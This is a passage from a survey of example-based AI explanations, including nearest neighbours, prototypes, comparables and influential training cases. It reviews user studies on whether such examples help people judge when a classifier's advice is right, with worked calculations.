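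Accuracy was 54.55% with examples from the predicted species alone and 64.58% with examples from five species. The table's acceptance rates and experimental accuracy come from the published results, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Predicted species only | Five likeliest species |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Correct judgements in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |
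| Correct judgements if the AI is right in 50% | 56.6% | 64.5% |
| Correct judgements if the AI is right in 88.6% | 83.2% | 76.3% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| c | −1.05 | −0.43 |

Part of the ten-point difference in accuracy comes from the mix of photographs. The AI was wrong in 53% of the cases judged by the group that saw one species and in 50% of those judged by the other group. If the AI had been right in half the cases for both groups, the difference would be about eight points.

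People who saw rival species became much more sceptical and rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones. But they also got better at telling the two apart (their d′ was higher), so scepticism probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the group that saw only the predicted species had been equally sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, it would have scored about 60% on an even mix of the two. By this estimate, greater scepticism accounts for roughly half of the eight-point difference and better discrimination for the other half. Even with the best possible level of scepticism, that group's d′ of 0.58 would give only about 61%.

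The evidence for better discrimination is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the fall in acceptance. The difference in d′ is 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.51 if every judgement is treated as independent. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person judged 30 photographs and people varied widely.

The experiment also changed two things at once: users in the five-species group saw four rival species, and they saw only one picture of the predicted species, while the other users saw five. They may have accepted fewer labels because they saw fewer pictures of the predicted species, regardless of what the other four pictures showed. A group that saw only one picture of the predicted species would have separated these effects, and a group that saw no examples would have shown whether either format was better than the label alone.

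As with the patch-matched examples, whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy and how harmful its mistakes are. At this system's normal accuracy of 88.59%, both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every label, and the five-species group would do worst. The two formats would give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 71% of the time. Out of 100 birds labelled by the real system, users who saw five species would accept about three fewer wrong labels than the other group and reject about ten more right ones. The five-species format would be better only if accepting a wrong label were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn that a set of alternatives could undermine people's confidence when decisions are urgent and high-stakes.

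The experiment may understate the value of rival examples for two reasons. First, participants judged labels after the comparator had already corrected some mistakes, such as the lazuli bunting, and the mistakes that remained were probably harder for people too. Second, participants could only accept or reject the label, so the experiment did not measure whether pictures of rivals help people name the right species.

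### Typical examples and near misses

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments in which 349 people judged a classifier's labels for handwritten digits. Participants rated the classifier's mistakes as more correct when they also saw the three nearest training images. All the mistakes were close calls, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, drew examples only from the predicted class but chose typical images instead of those closest to the new image. Their method computes a pixel-by-pixel median of all training images in the class and finds the regions that most influence the classifier. It then selects the three training images that differ least from the median image in those regions. The new image is not used in this comparison, so the selected images are more like prototypes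 than neighbours.

Ford and Keane tested the method on 98 English speakers who judged labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, people who saw typical images rated wrong labels 2.49 on average, while people who saw the closest images rated them 2.83. Ratings of right labels were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. People who saw typical images also judged more labels correctly (70% against 65%) and took about 13 seconds per image, compared with 16.

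In this experiment, people became more critical of wrong answers without becoming more critical of right ones. This is better evidence than the bird study provides that people improved at telling right answers from wrong ones. They probably improved because typical images show what a class normally looks like, so a digit from another class stands out. The method may work less well outside this test, because the digits were clean and centred, and a class of birds that includes males, females and young has no single typical appearance. The experiment also had no group without examples.

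The best example may also lie near the boundary between two classes. Ford and Keane cite work from 2004 which found that such cases often explain a decision better than the closest case. A refused loan applicant, for instance, may learn more from a slightly stronger application that was approved than from another that was refused. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to influential training cases by adding contrasting cases to those that support the AI's answer.

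An AI can also name an alternative without showing any examples of it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. The paper interprets this difference as overreliance. But accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong, so the second answer may have been of little use there. A second answer can correct a mistake only when it is right, as it was for about half of the bird classifier's errors.

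### Cases the AI got wrong

Examples can give more direct evidence of the AI's reliability if the screen shows how the AI performed on them. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) presented similar cases with the model's prediction and often the true outcome. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version for census data that shows the two nearest neighbours, each with its true label and the AI's label.

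In the loan example, the screen might show a borrower whose file was nearly the same as the applicant's. The AI would have refused this borrower, who repaid the loan. The decision-maker then knows that the AI is wrong about at least one very similar person. If the screen showed only that the borrower repaid, the decision-maker would have to work out what the AI would have recommended.

Nguyen and colleagues (2023) note that image classifiers usually classify nearly all their own training images correctly. If the neighbours shown in this format come from the training data, such an AI will look almost faultless even in areas where it often fails on new cases. To show its mistakes, designers need cases it was not trained on and whose outcomes are known.

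## When the machine's measure of similarity differs from a person's

A system that retrieves nearest neighbours measures similarity by distance in its embedding, while the person who sees them judges it by eye. The results can differ because a network that learns to classify only has to separate the classes, so it can ignore anything that doesn't help with that, even features that are obvious to people.

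Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, using pictures of two fictional insect species. Head and body size determine the species, while tail length and texture are irrelevant. A classifier's nearest neighbour for a rough insect with a long tail may therefore be a smooth insect with a short tail and the same head and body size. The two look very different to a person who doesn't know which features matter. If the closest example of the other species has a long tail and a rough texture, that person will probably pick the wrong species, even though the insect is easy for the classifier. Classifiers of real images may also use patterns that people cannot see.

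The mismatch also affects current general-purpose embeddings. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of words or pictures was more alike. The participants' answers agreed only partly with 12 widely used embedding models.

### Training on labels and similarity judgements together

Matching images part by part, as CHM-Corr does, is one way to make neighbours more convincing to the eye. Liu and colleagues instead change the embedding itself:

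1. They show people a reference image and two others, and ask which of the two looks more like the reference. Each answer is a triplet. For photographs of butterflies and moths, 80 online workers supplied 4,000 triplets. For chest X-rays, 100 workers supplied 2,000.
2. In a filtered version, they drop triplets in which people chose an image from the wrong class over one from the right class. This removed about 16% of the butterfly and moth triplets.
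3. They train one network on the class labels and the triplets together.
4. They retrieve the nearest training images by Euclidean distance in the new embedding.

Training minimises this loss:

loss = λ × [−Σ log p(y | x)] + (1 − λ) × [Σ max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0)]

The first sum covers the labelled images and is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label y for each image x. The second covers the triplets, each of which contains a reference image r, the image a that people found more similar to it, and the other image b. The distance between two embeddings is d. A triplet adds nothing to the loss when b is at least 1 farther from r than a is. The weight λ balances the two goals and was 0.5 in the main experiments.

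Suppose a is at distance 2.0 from the reference and b is at 1.5. This order is wrong, and the triplet's term is 2.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. If training changes the distances to 1.2 and 1.8, the order is right but the gap is still too small, so the term is 0.4. At 1.0 and 2.2, the gap is large enough and the term is 0.

The fictional insects allowed the researchers to simulate a person with a known sense of similarity. The simulated person saw the nearest example of each species, without the AI's answer, and chose the species whose example looked more similar. In one setting, looks were a fairly good guide to species, and copying the label of the most similar-looking insect was right 92% of the time. The simulated person chose correctly 89.7% of the time with an ordinary classifier's embedding, 86.8% with an embedding trained only on triplets and 94.9% with the combined one. When looks were no guide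 to species, the combined embedding gave no real advantage (75.9% against 75.3%).

This gain depended on filtering the triplets. Without it, the combined embedding gave 88.0% in the 92% setting, slightly less than the ordinary embedding. Triplets that compared two insects of the same species, and so contained no label information, gave 96.0%, while triplets made from the labels alone gave 72.3%, so the benefit didn't come simply from extra information about the labels. An embedding seems to help most when it learns how people see differences within a class without also learning their classification mistakes.

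### What people did with the retrieved examples

In the experiments with real people, each participant saw an image alongside one example from each class, with no AI recommendation, and chose the image's class. About 30 people took part in each butterfly and moth condition. The table gives their accuracy and that of the people who judged X-rays, who did not need medical training to take part.

| Examples shown | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
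|---|---|---|
| Random example from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest from each class, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Nearest from each class, combined embedding | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other, ordinary embedding | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Nearest from predicted class, farthest from the other, combined embedding | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The ordinary classifier's neighbours were worse than random examples on butterflies and moths, and no better on X-rays. The combined embedding gave large gains in both tasks, but the reason is unclear. When 30 people compared the examples that the two embeddings retrieved from the predicted class, they found the combined embedding's choice more similar only 53% of the time. On X-rays the figure was 52%, indistinguishable from chance. A simulation with a triplet-trained network in place of a person had predicted the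 same accuracy, 87.5%, for both butterfly embeddings. The butterfly test also had only 40 images, so a few unusual examples could have had a large effect. The experiments show that the choice of embedding can make a large difference to people, but they don't show that visual similarity accounts for the whole gain.

They also reveal little about whether people can catch AI errors. The classifiers were about 97% accurate, and the butterfly classifier made only one mistake in the 40 test images, so examples that simply lead people to the AI's answer do very well. This is clearest in the last two rows of the table, where the system deliberately pairs a close match from the predicted class with a poor match from the other. When the AI is wrong, this pairing makes the wrong class look like the obvious choice. Liu and colleagues call it persuasive support and advise against using it in practice.

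### Adjusting an example until it matches

Another remedy is to keep an imperfect neighbour and account for how it differs from the present case. Property valuers do this when they start from the sale price of a similar house, called a comparable, and adjust it for differences in size or condition. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI predictions. The system changes the comparable's attributes in steps until they match those of the present house, and adjusts the price at each step according to how the AI's prediction changes. The intermediate houses are counterfactuals, and the researchers call the sequence a trace.

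In one example from their interface, a comparable sold for $600,000. It has 1,180 square feet of living area, while the house to be valued has 910. Adjusting for the smaller area lowers the price by $76,800. Raising the condition grade from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and changing the distance to the city centre from 2.39 to 2.34 miles adds $44,800. The adjusted price is about $571,000. A second comparable sold for $710,000 and comes to about $662,000 after its own adjustments. The system weights the two adjusted prices at 46% and 54%, based on each comparable's similarity to the house, so its estimate is 0.46 × 571,000 + 0.54 × 662,000, or about $620,000.

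A user can check the steps. A valuer might doubt that moving a house 0.05 miles, about 80 metres, is worth $44,800. The screen also shows that the AI valued the comparables at $554,400 and $630,000, well below their sale prices. The user therefore has reason to suspect that its prediction of $504,600 for the present house is also too low.

The system computes a trace by fitting a chain of straight-line segments to the AI's predictions between the two houses. It penalises traces that change many attributes at once, return to the same attribute, reverse direction or take very uneven steps. These penalties make the trace easier to read but less faithful to the AI's predictions. In the example, the AI values the present house $125,400 below the second comparable, but the trace deducts only about $48,000.

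Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each saw one to four comparables per case, in one of four conditions:

- Comparables with an average weighted by similarity.
- Comparables with a single linear formula fitted to all of them.
- Comparables with adjustments from a linear formula fitted around each one.
- Comparables with trace adjustments.

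Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. With trace adjustments, the midpoints were closer to the true value than in the other three conditions (p < 0.0001), and the ranges were narrower (p = 0.0008). Participants also did better on a score that rewards narrow, well-placed ranges. They did about equally well in the other three conditions, so simple linear adjustments did not clearly help. Errors fell when people had two comparables instead of one and rose between three and four. People did not find the traces significantly easier to use.

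The narrower ranges could still be wrong. If a trace followed the AI exactly, the adjusted price would equal the comparable's sale price plus the difference between the AI's valuations of the two houses. Any error in its valuation of the present house would then enter every adjusted price. Four adjusted prices could agree closely and all be $50,000 too high, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent valuers. Yet in an earlier study with 25 students, one participant said that small differences between the adjusted prices increased their confidence. The main experiment also had no group that saw the AI's prediction without comparables, so it shows which kind of comparable works best but not how much comparables add to the advice.

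Five property professionals generally liked the traces, particularly because they change one attribute at a time, as the professionals do in their own work. One objected that the houses between the comparable and the house being valued have no market prices, so each further step could add uncertainty.

### The same neighbours in different displays

Whether people see the relevant similarity can depend on how the same examples are displayed. In *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked 33 staff members of a US national laboratory to accept or reject a classifier's labels for leaves. The explanations contained training leaves from the predicted class and from neighbouring classes. Participants saw these leaves either as grey photographs or as rose charts, which are circular diagrams of the 14 measurements the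 classifier used. The leaves were arranged in a grid with one column per class, a tree leading from the leaf being classified to other classes, or a network of linked neighbours. Every participant used all the formats, as well as versions without examples.

People made many more good decisions with photographs than with charts, a difference of about 1.9 standard deviations. Photographs reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so people were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Their decisions with photographs were nearly perfect, although the classifier was right in only 20 of the 27 main trials per format. The layout made little difference with photographs, but with charts people did better with the tree than with the grid, even though most preferred the grid.

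Two features of the experiment probably gave the photographs an advantage. The charts were hard to interpret because they left out the names of the measurements. Participants could also gradually learn to recognise the ten species because they found out after every decision whether the classifier had been right, feedback that clinicians rarely get so quickly.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of a richer display with 11 physicians and three medical students. A classifier assigned single heartbeats from electrocardiograms to one of four types. The screen showed the 50 nearest training heartbeats of any type as a row of coloured dots, with a bar chart of their types. Users could select dots to see those heartbeats overlaid. In another condition, they could also stretch,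 compress, amplify or dampen part of the heartbeat being classified and watch its neighbours change. For comparison, everyone also used a feature attribution display, which highlighted important parts of the heartbeat and gave the probability of the predicted type.

The last column below is calculated from the average rates at which participants agreed with the classifier.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
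|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 64% | 73% | −0.25 |
| Neighbours | 70% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% | 0.44 |

When shown feature attributions, participants agreed with the classifier more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of them initially leaned towards the correct type but then persuaded themselves that the classifier's wrong answer was right. When shown neighbours, participants could compare clinical details. One rejected a prediction of "normal" because the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump early in the heartbeat, and the heartbeat being classified did not.

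These figures are only suggestive, since each participant judged four wrong answers per display and "not sure" counted as not agreeing. The attribution display also showed no heartbeats of other types, so part of the advantage may come from seeing those. The editor did not improve discrimination further. Ten participants used it to test ideas about the classifier, for example that stretching a narrow heartbeat would make the model classify it as normal. They became more confident when the model responded as they expected, but a model can do that and still misclassify the original heartbeat.

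### Faithfulness to the model and usefulness for the decision

Liu and colleagues train a single network both to classify and to find examples, because they object to finding examples with a separate network trained only on people's judgements. They argue that such examples would persuade people without justifying the AI's answer, since the measure of similarity used to choose them played no part in that answer.

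Examples chosen to match human judgements of similarity can also hide a shortage of training data. In the electrocardiogram study, some physicians were confused when the neighbours looked unlike the present heartbeat. One likely reason was that the training data contained few heartbeats of that type; one of the abnormal types made up only 2.7% of the data. Better-looking matches might have concealed this shortage. Still, the physicians understood this reason only when the researchers explained it, so a direct warning about scarce data would probably serve them better than strange neighbours.

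The main reply to the objection is that a decision-maker has to judge the case, and a description of the model may not help with that. A past heartbeat with a reliable diagnosis is evidence about the present one regardless of how the system found it, just as a picture in a textbook would be. The leaf experiment supports this view, because people decided better with photographs than with charts, even though the charts were closer to what the classifier used and the photographs contained details it never received. In the experiment with Kannada digits, people caught more errors with Ford and Keane's typical examples than with ordinary neighbours, although the typical examples were farther from the new image (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92).

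A separate measure of similarity may be more useful when the AI is wrong. Neighbours from the classifier's own embedding tend to reflect its mistakes, whereas another measure could retrieve cases that contradict its prediction. This can work only if the system searches all classes and shows the true labels. The screen should present the results as similar past cases, not as the AI's reasons.

It also matters who judges similarity. Liu and colleagues warn that online workers may compare X-rays by superficial features and that their judgements could introduce bias against some groups of patients. Specialists could supply the triplets instead, or clinicians could steer the search towards the features they care about. But matching human judgements does not help someone who is checking whether a model relies on the wrong features, because that person needs to see the cases the model itself treats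 as similar, including those that make no sense to a human.

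## Prototypes and classifiers that reason from typical parts

A system that retrieves neighbours searches for new examples for each new case. Designers can instead fix a small set of examples in advance and show how each new case relates to them. These prototypes may be real cases that an algorithm selects to represent a dataset. They may also be cases, or parts of cases, that a network learns to use when it calculates its answer.

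### Selecting typical cases and exceptions

A set of typical cases can give a false picture of a dataset because it leaves out the unusual ones. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore argue that people also need "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both. It chooses prototypes that minimise the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far the prototypes as a group differ from the whole dataset:

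MMD² = average similarity among all cases − 2 × average similarity between cases and prototypes + average similarity among prototypes

The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

Suppose a bank has refused ten applications: six from people with low incomes, three from people in new jobs and one from a person with many late payments. Two applications have a similarity of 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between each group's share of the cases and its share of the prototypes. The three prototypes with the lowest MMD² are two low-income applicants and one with a new job, which give 0.016, compared with 0.127 for one from each group. The late payer's group makes up 10% of the cases and none of the prototypes. This is the largest gap of any group, so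 the late payer becomes the criticism.

A large dataset has too many possible sets of prototypes to try them all, so the method adds one prototype at a time, always choosing the one that improves the score most. In seminar slides on the paper, Gao (2017) gives the conditions under which this shortcut reaches at least 63% of the best possible score. In a dataset of 100 cases, the similarity between any two cases must be no more than about a millionth of a case's similarity to itself. Real data will rarely meet that condition, so the argument for the method depends on how well it works in practice.

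Kim, Khanna and Koyejo report a pilot study in which the selected cases helped people understand and reason about data. A loan officer could treat a criticism, a case the prototypes represent poorly, as a warning that the prototypes are a poor guide to similar applicants. But the AI may still be accurate for those applicants.

### How ProtoPNet compares parts of an image

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, makes prototypes part of the classifier itself. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced it, compares its reasoning to the way people explain a classification: this bird is a lazuli bunting because its breast looks like that lazuli bunting's breast. The network works as follows:

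1. It converts the photograph into a grid of patches, each with its own embedding.
2. For each prototype, it measures the squared distance to every patch and keeps the smallest one, d.
3. It turns d into a similarity score, ln((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The score is high when d is close to 0 and approaches 0 as d grows.
4. It multiplies the scores by learned weights, adds them up for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

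Suppose each patch embedding had only two numbers and a photograph had four patches, at (1, 0), (3, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 2). A prototype for the blue head of a lazuli bunting is at (3, 1.5). The squared distances are 6.25, 0.25, 9.25 and 1.25, so the second patch matches best and the similarity score is ln(1.25/0.25) = 1.61. The table adds three more prototypes.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity score |
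|---|---|---|
| Lazuli bunting, blue head | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Lazuli bunting, orange breast | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Indigo bunting, blue head | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| Indigo bunting, blue breast | 4.00 | 0.22 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the totals are 2.71 for lazuli bunting and 2.01 for indigo bunting, which correspond to probabilities of 67% and 33%. The head slightly favours the wrong species, but the breast determines the answer.

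During training, the network learns to place each image close to at least one prototype of its own class and far from the prototypes of other classes. A learned prototype starts as a list of numbers, so the system links it to the closest patch in the training images to give people something to look at. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes this step. The loss in accuracy can be small. On a task with 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within about 3% of an ordinary network's.

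ProtoPNet's prototypes help produce its answer, unlike neighbours looked up after the decision. But the network supplies only patches and scores. Descriptions such as "blue head" come from the person looking at the patches, who has to guess why the network scored them as similar.

### Whether people see the same similarity

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two prototype networks and two kinds of heatmap on photographs of birds. Participants could not see the species names, so they had to judge each prediction by its explanation. The prototype networks were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no decisions about whether a prototype is present. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. A separate group of 50 people judged each method. The last column is calculated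 from the published rates.

| Explanation | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet users were better than Grad-CAM users at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but about as good as BagNet users, so prototypes had no general advantage over heatmaps. Individuals also differed greatly, and each method had its own screen design.

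In another task, participants saw explanations for four candidate species and chose the one they thought was correct. When the AI's first choice was right, people chose correctly 71% of the time with Grad-CAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26%. The researchers report no such figure for the prototype networks, so this task doesn't show whether prototypes can help people notice the AI's mistakes.

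Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues (2021) found no significant relationship either, but this is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it may seem. The reported correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 apparently compare people's ratings with the rank of each match. Since rank 1 is the closest match, negative correlations are in the expected direction. The p-values are also consistent with a comparison of only ten ranks, which could detect only a strong relationship.

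Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to parts of this design. They argued that people interpret detailed rating scales differently, so they asked online workers to make simpler choices. They also argued that the rectangles around the patches often covered more than the network had used, so they outlined the strongly matching area instead. They tested six prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs and their wild relatives.

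Workers accepted 65.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes as showing a relevant part of the subject, and 95.2% of those from TesNet, a later network designed to learn more distinct prototypes. But they judged the prototype to be similar to the part of the new image that the network had matched it with in only 40.4% of cases for ProtoPNet and 43.0% for TesNet, and the other networks did worse. So people could often see what a prototype showed without seeing why the network had matched it to the photograph.

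Workers could still predict ProtoPNet's answer 96% of the time, but they may not have understood the matches. The screen gave each prototype's class number and relative confidence, so they could have worked out the answer from those numbers without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only photographs for which the ten most active prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. For ProtoPool, a network that shares prototypes between classes, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of its answers on birds, so a screen showing the top ten would usually leave out much of that network's reasoning.

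How a network learns its prototypes can make the matches more convincing. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find recurring patterns in electrocardiograms without diagnoses, using several recordings from the same patient as examples of what should look alike. They then assigned the patterns to diagnoses and linked each pattern to a real recording. Seven final-year medical students judged 20 electrocardiograms covering four diagnoses, comparing this network with one that had learned its prototypes directly from diagnoses.

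The students accepted 91.4% of ProtoSSL's prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, against 66.4% for the other network. They found 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches with the patient's recording convincing, against 67.9%. All seven students must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both measures, because the p-value of 0.0156 for each comparison is the smallest this test can give with seven people. The students agreed only modestly about individual cases. The other network was slightly more accurate at diagnosis, scoring 0.900 against ProtoSSL's 0.881 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

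These matches convinced people more often than those in the bird and car tests. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) likewise reports that ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses agreed with a radiologist's view. But Song and colleagues used only recordings that both networks had diagnosed correctly. If ProtoSSL's matches look equally convincing when its diagnosis is wrong, they could worsen overreliance.

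### Separating the explanation from the prediction

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype network on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The network sorts recordings from intensive care into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns, and everything else. It compares whole 50-second recordings by the angle between their embeddings. It has five prototypes for each of the six categories, and one for each of the 15 pairs of categories to represent recordings that fall between them.

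Eight people with clinical backgrounds but no specialist EEG training classified 100 recordings with the AI and the same 100 without it, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 71% with the AI and 47% without it. Practice is unlikely to explain most of this difference, because the three people who used the AI first were still 20 percentage points more accurate with it, compared with 27 points for the five who worked without it first.

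The AI's screen, however, showed a prototype next to a bar chart of each category's probability. No group saw the bar chart alone, so the experiment cannot separate the prototype's effect from the prediction's. Participants who ignored the prototype and always chose the tallest bar might have improved just as much. One user commented that the probabilities were useful, and another that the AI was worst at finding comparable recordings. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, leaving out the ambiguous ones where prototypes for pairs of categories might have helped most.

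Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, added the missing comparison by testing AI estimates with and without prototype explanations. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. They worked alone in stage 1, with the AI's estimate in stage 2, and with both the estimate and prototype explanations in stage 3. The AI was an adapted ProtoPNet that gave ages in ranges of about two weeks. Its explanations used heatmaps and boxes to show which parts of the image looked like parts of training images of a known age.

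The clinicians' average error in estimating fetal age fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates, then to 14.3 when explanations were added. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so it was more accurate than the clinicians were, even with its help. Clinicians normally work out fetal age from measurements, and these had no training in judging it by eye, so they had good reason to follow the AI.

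With explanations, six people made smaller errors, by up to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues compared the two stages as if different people had taken part in each (p = 0.6). A paired test on the ten published changes gives p of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. The study was therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

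Some individual differences seem to reflect how closely people followed the AI. One participant's estimates fell within the AI's range 49% of the time before the explanations and 98% afterwards, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement dropped from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant said the explanations had made them lose interest in the AI's opinion. Another complained that the heatmaps and boxes often had no relation to the image. Age and experience did not predict who benefited, but people who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more.

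The researchers also had to define appropriate reliance for estimates, which can be more or less wrong. For each image, they checked whether the AI's estimate was more accurate than the person's unaided one, and whether the person's later estimate moved closer to the AI's. Reliance is appropriate if the person moves closer to a more accurate AI estimate or does not move closer to a less accurate one. Moving closer to a less accurate estimate is overreliance, and failing to move closer to a more accurate one is underreliance.

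This definition avoids having to decide how many days' error makes an estimate "wrong". But it can count an improvement as overreliance. Suppose a fetus is 180 days old, the clinician first says 170 and the AI says 192. The AI's estimate is slightly worse, so moving to 178 counts as overreliance, although it cuts the clinician's error from ten days to two. The definition also treats a one-day shift the same as complete acceptance, so ordinary variation between a clinician's two estimates can look like reliance.

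By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, not a significant difference. In the stage with explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance, so these clinicians would have gained more from following the AI more often than from trusting it less.

### Prototype images compared with boxes on chest radiographs

In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States diagnosed eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. They looked at each radiograph before seeing the advice, which was right for six of the eight. One group saw boxes on the radiograph marking the areas that supported the AI's diagnosis, much as a feature attribution would. The other group saw a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis,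 with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with prototypes. When it was wrong, the rates were 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with prototypes, with no evidence of a real difference. Each physician saw only two wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If these rates held elsewhere, prototypes would lead to more correct diagnoses than boxes only when the AI was right less than a quarter of the time.

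The results for individual radiographs suggest that boxes helped by showing physicians where to look. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians who saw boxes correctly diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a prototype. For a collapsed right lung, the figure was 97% in both groups. An image of another patient's broken rib shows what a fracture looks like but not which rib to check.

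The researchers also measured "simple trust", the amount of agreement with the advice divided by the seconds spent considering it. Quick agreement gives a high positive score, quick rejection gives a strongly negative score, and slow decisions of either kind give a score near zero. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe simple trust as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could increase overreliance.

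That interpretation is uncertain because the measure combines agreement with speed. A second radiograph takes longer to examine than a box, so physicians who saw prototypes could have scored lower even if they checked the advice no more thoroughly. They spent about four seconds longer on each recommendation, but the extra time did not clearly help them catch wrong advice.

The results also don't suggest that prototypes helped physicians tell right advice from wrong. If physicians accepted the advice every time they made a correct diagnosis after right advice or a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice, d′ would be about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with prototypes. Both figures are rough because they also reflect what physicians saw in the radiograph themselves.

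Three expert radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand, drawing tighter boxes and choosing more classic prototypes when the simulated AI was supposed to be confident. The experiment therefore compares carefully made versions of the two formats, whereas a real attribution method may highlight an irrelevant area and a real prototype network may choose a match that looks nothing like the patient's image. The boxes had a particular advantage because a radiologist who recognised the abnormality could mark exactly where it was.

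## Training cases that influenced the answer

Influential training cases are selected by how much removing them from the training data would change the AI's answer. Unlike neighbours and prototypes, they are not selected for what they look like, and they may even be mislabelled. Researchers call the search for these cases training data attribution.

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) compares two classifiers that correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish. One judged images by their raw pixels, and its most influential training images had pixel values close to the photograph's. The other was a neural network, and some of the training images that helped it most were pictures of dogs, presumably because they taught it to tell fish from dogs. Even a similar training example can count against the correct answer. In a test with handwritten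 digits, one training image of a 7 made the model less sure that another 7 was a 7.

### Estimating the effect of a removal

With 50,000 training cases, measuring every removal directly would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang instead used influence functions, a technique from statistics that estimates the effect from the model as it stands. The estimate relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a case, and on its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the model's parameters changes. The derivation has three steps:

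1. Training stops where the average loss over all n training cases is lowest, so the average gradient there is zero. Removing training case z takes away its share, (1/n)∇L(z), and the remaining gradients no longer cancel out.
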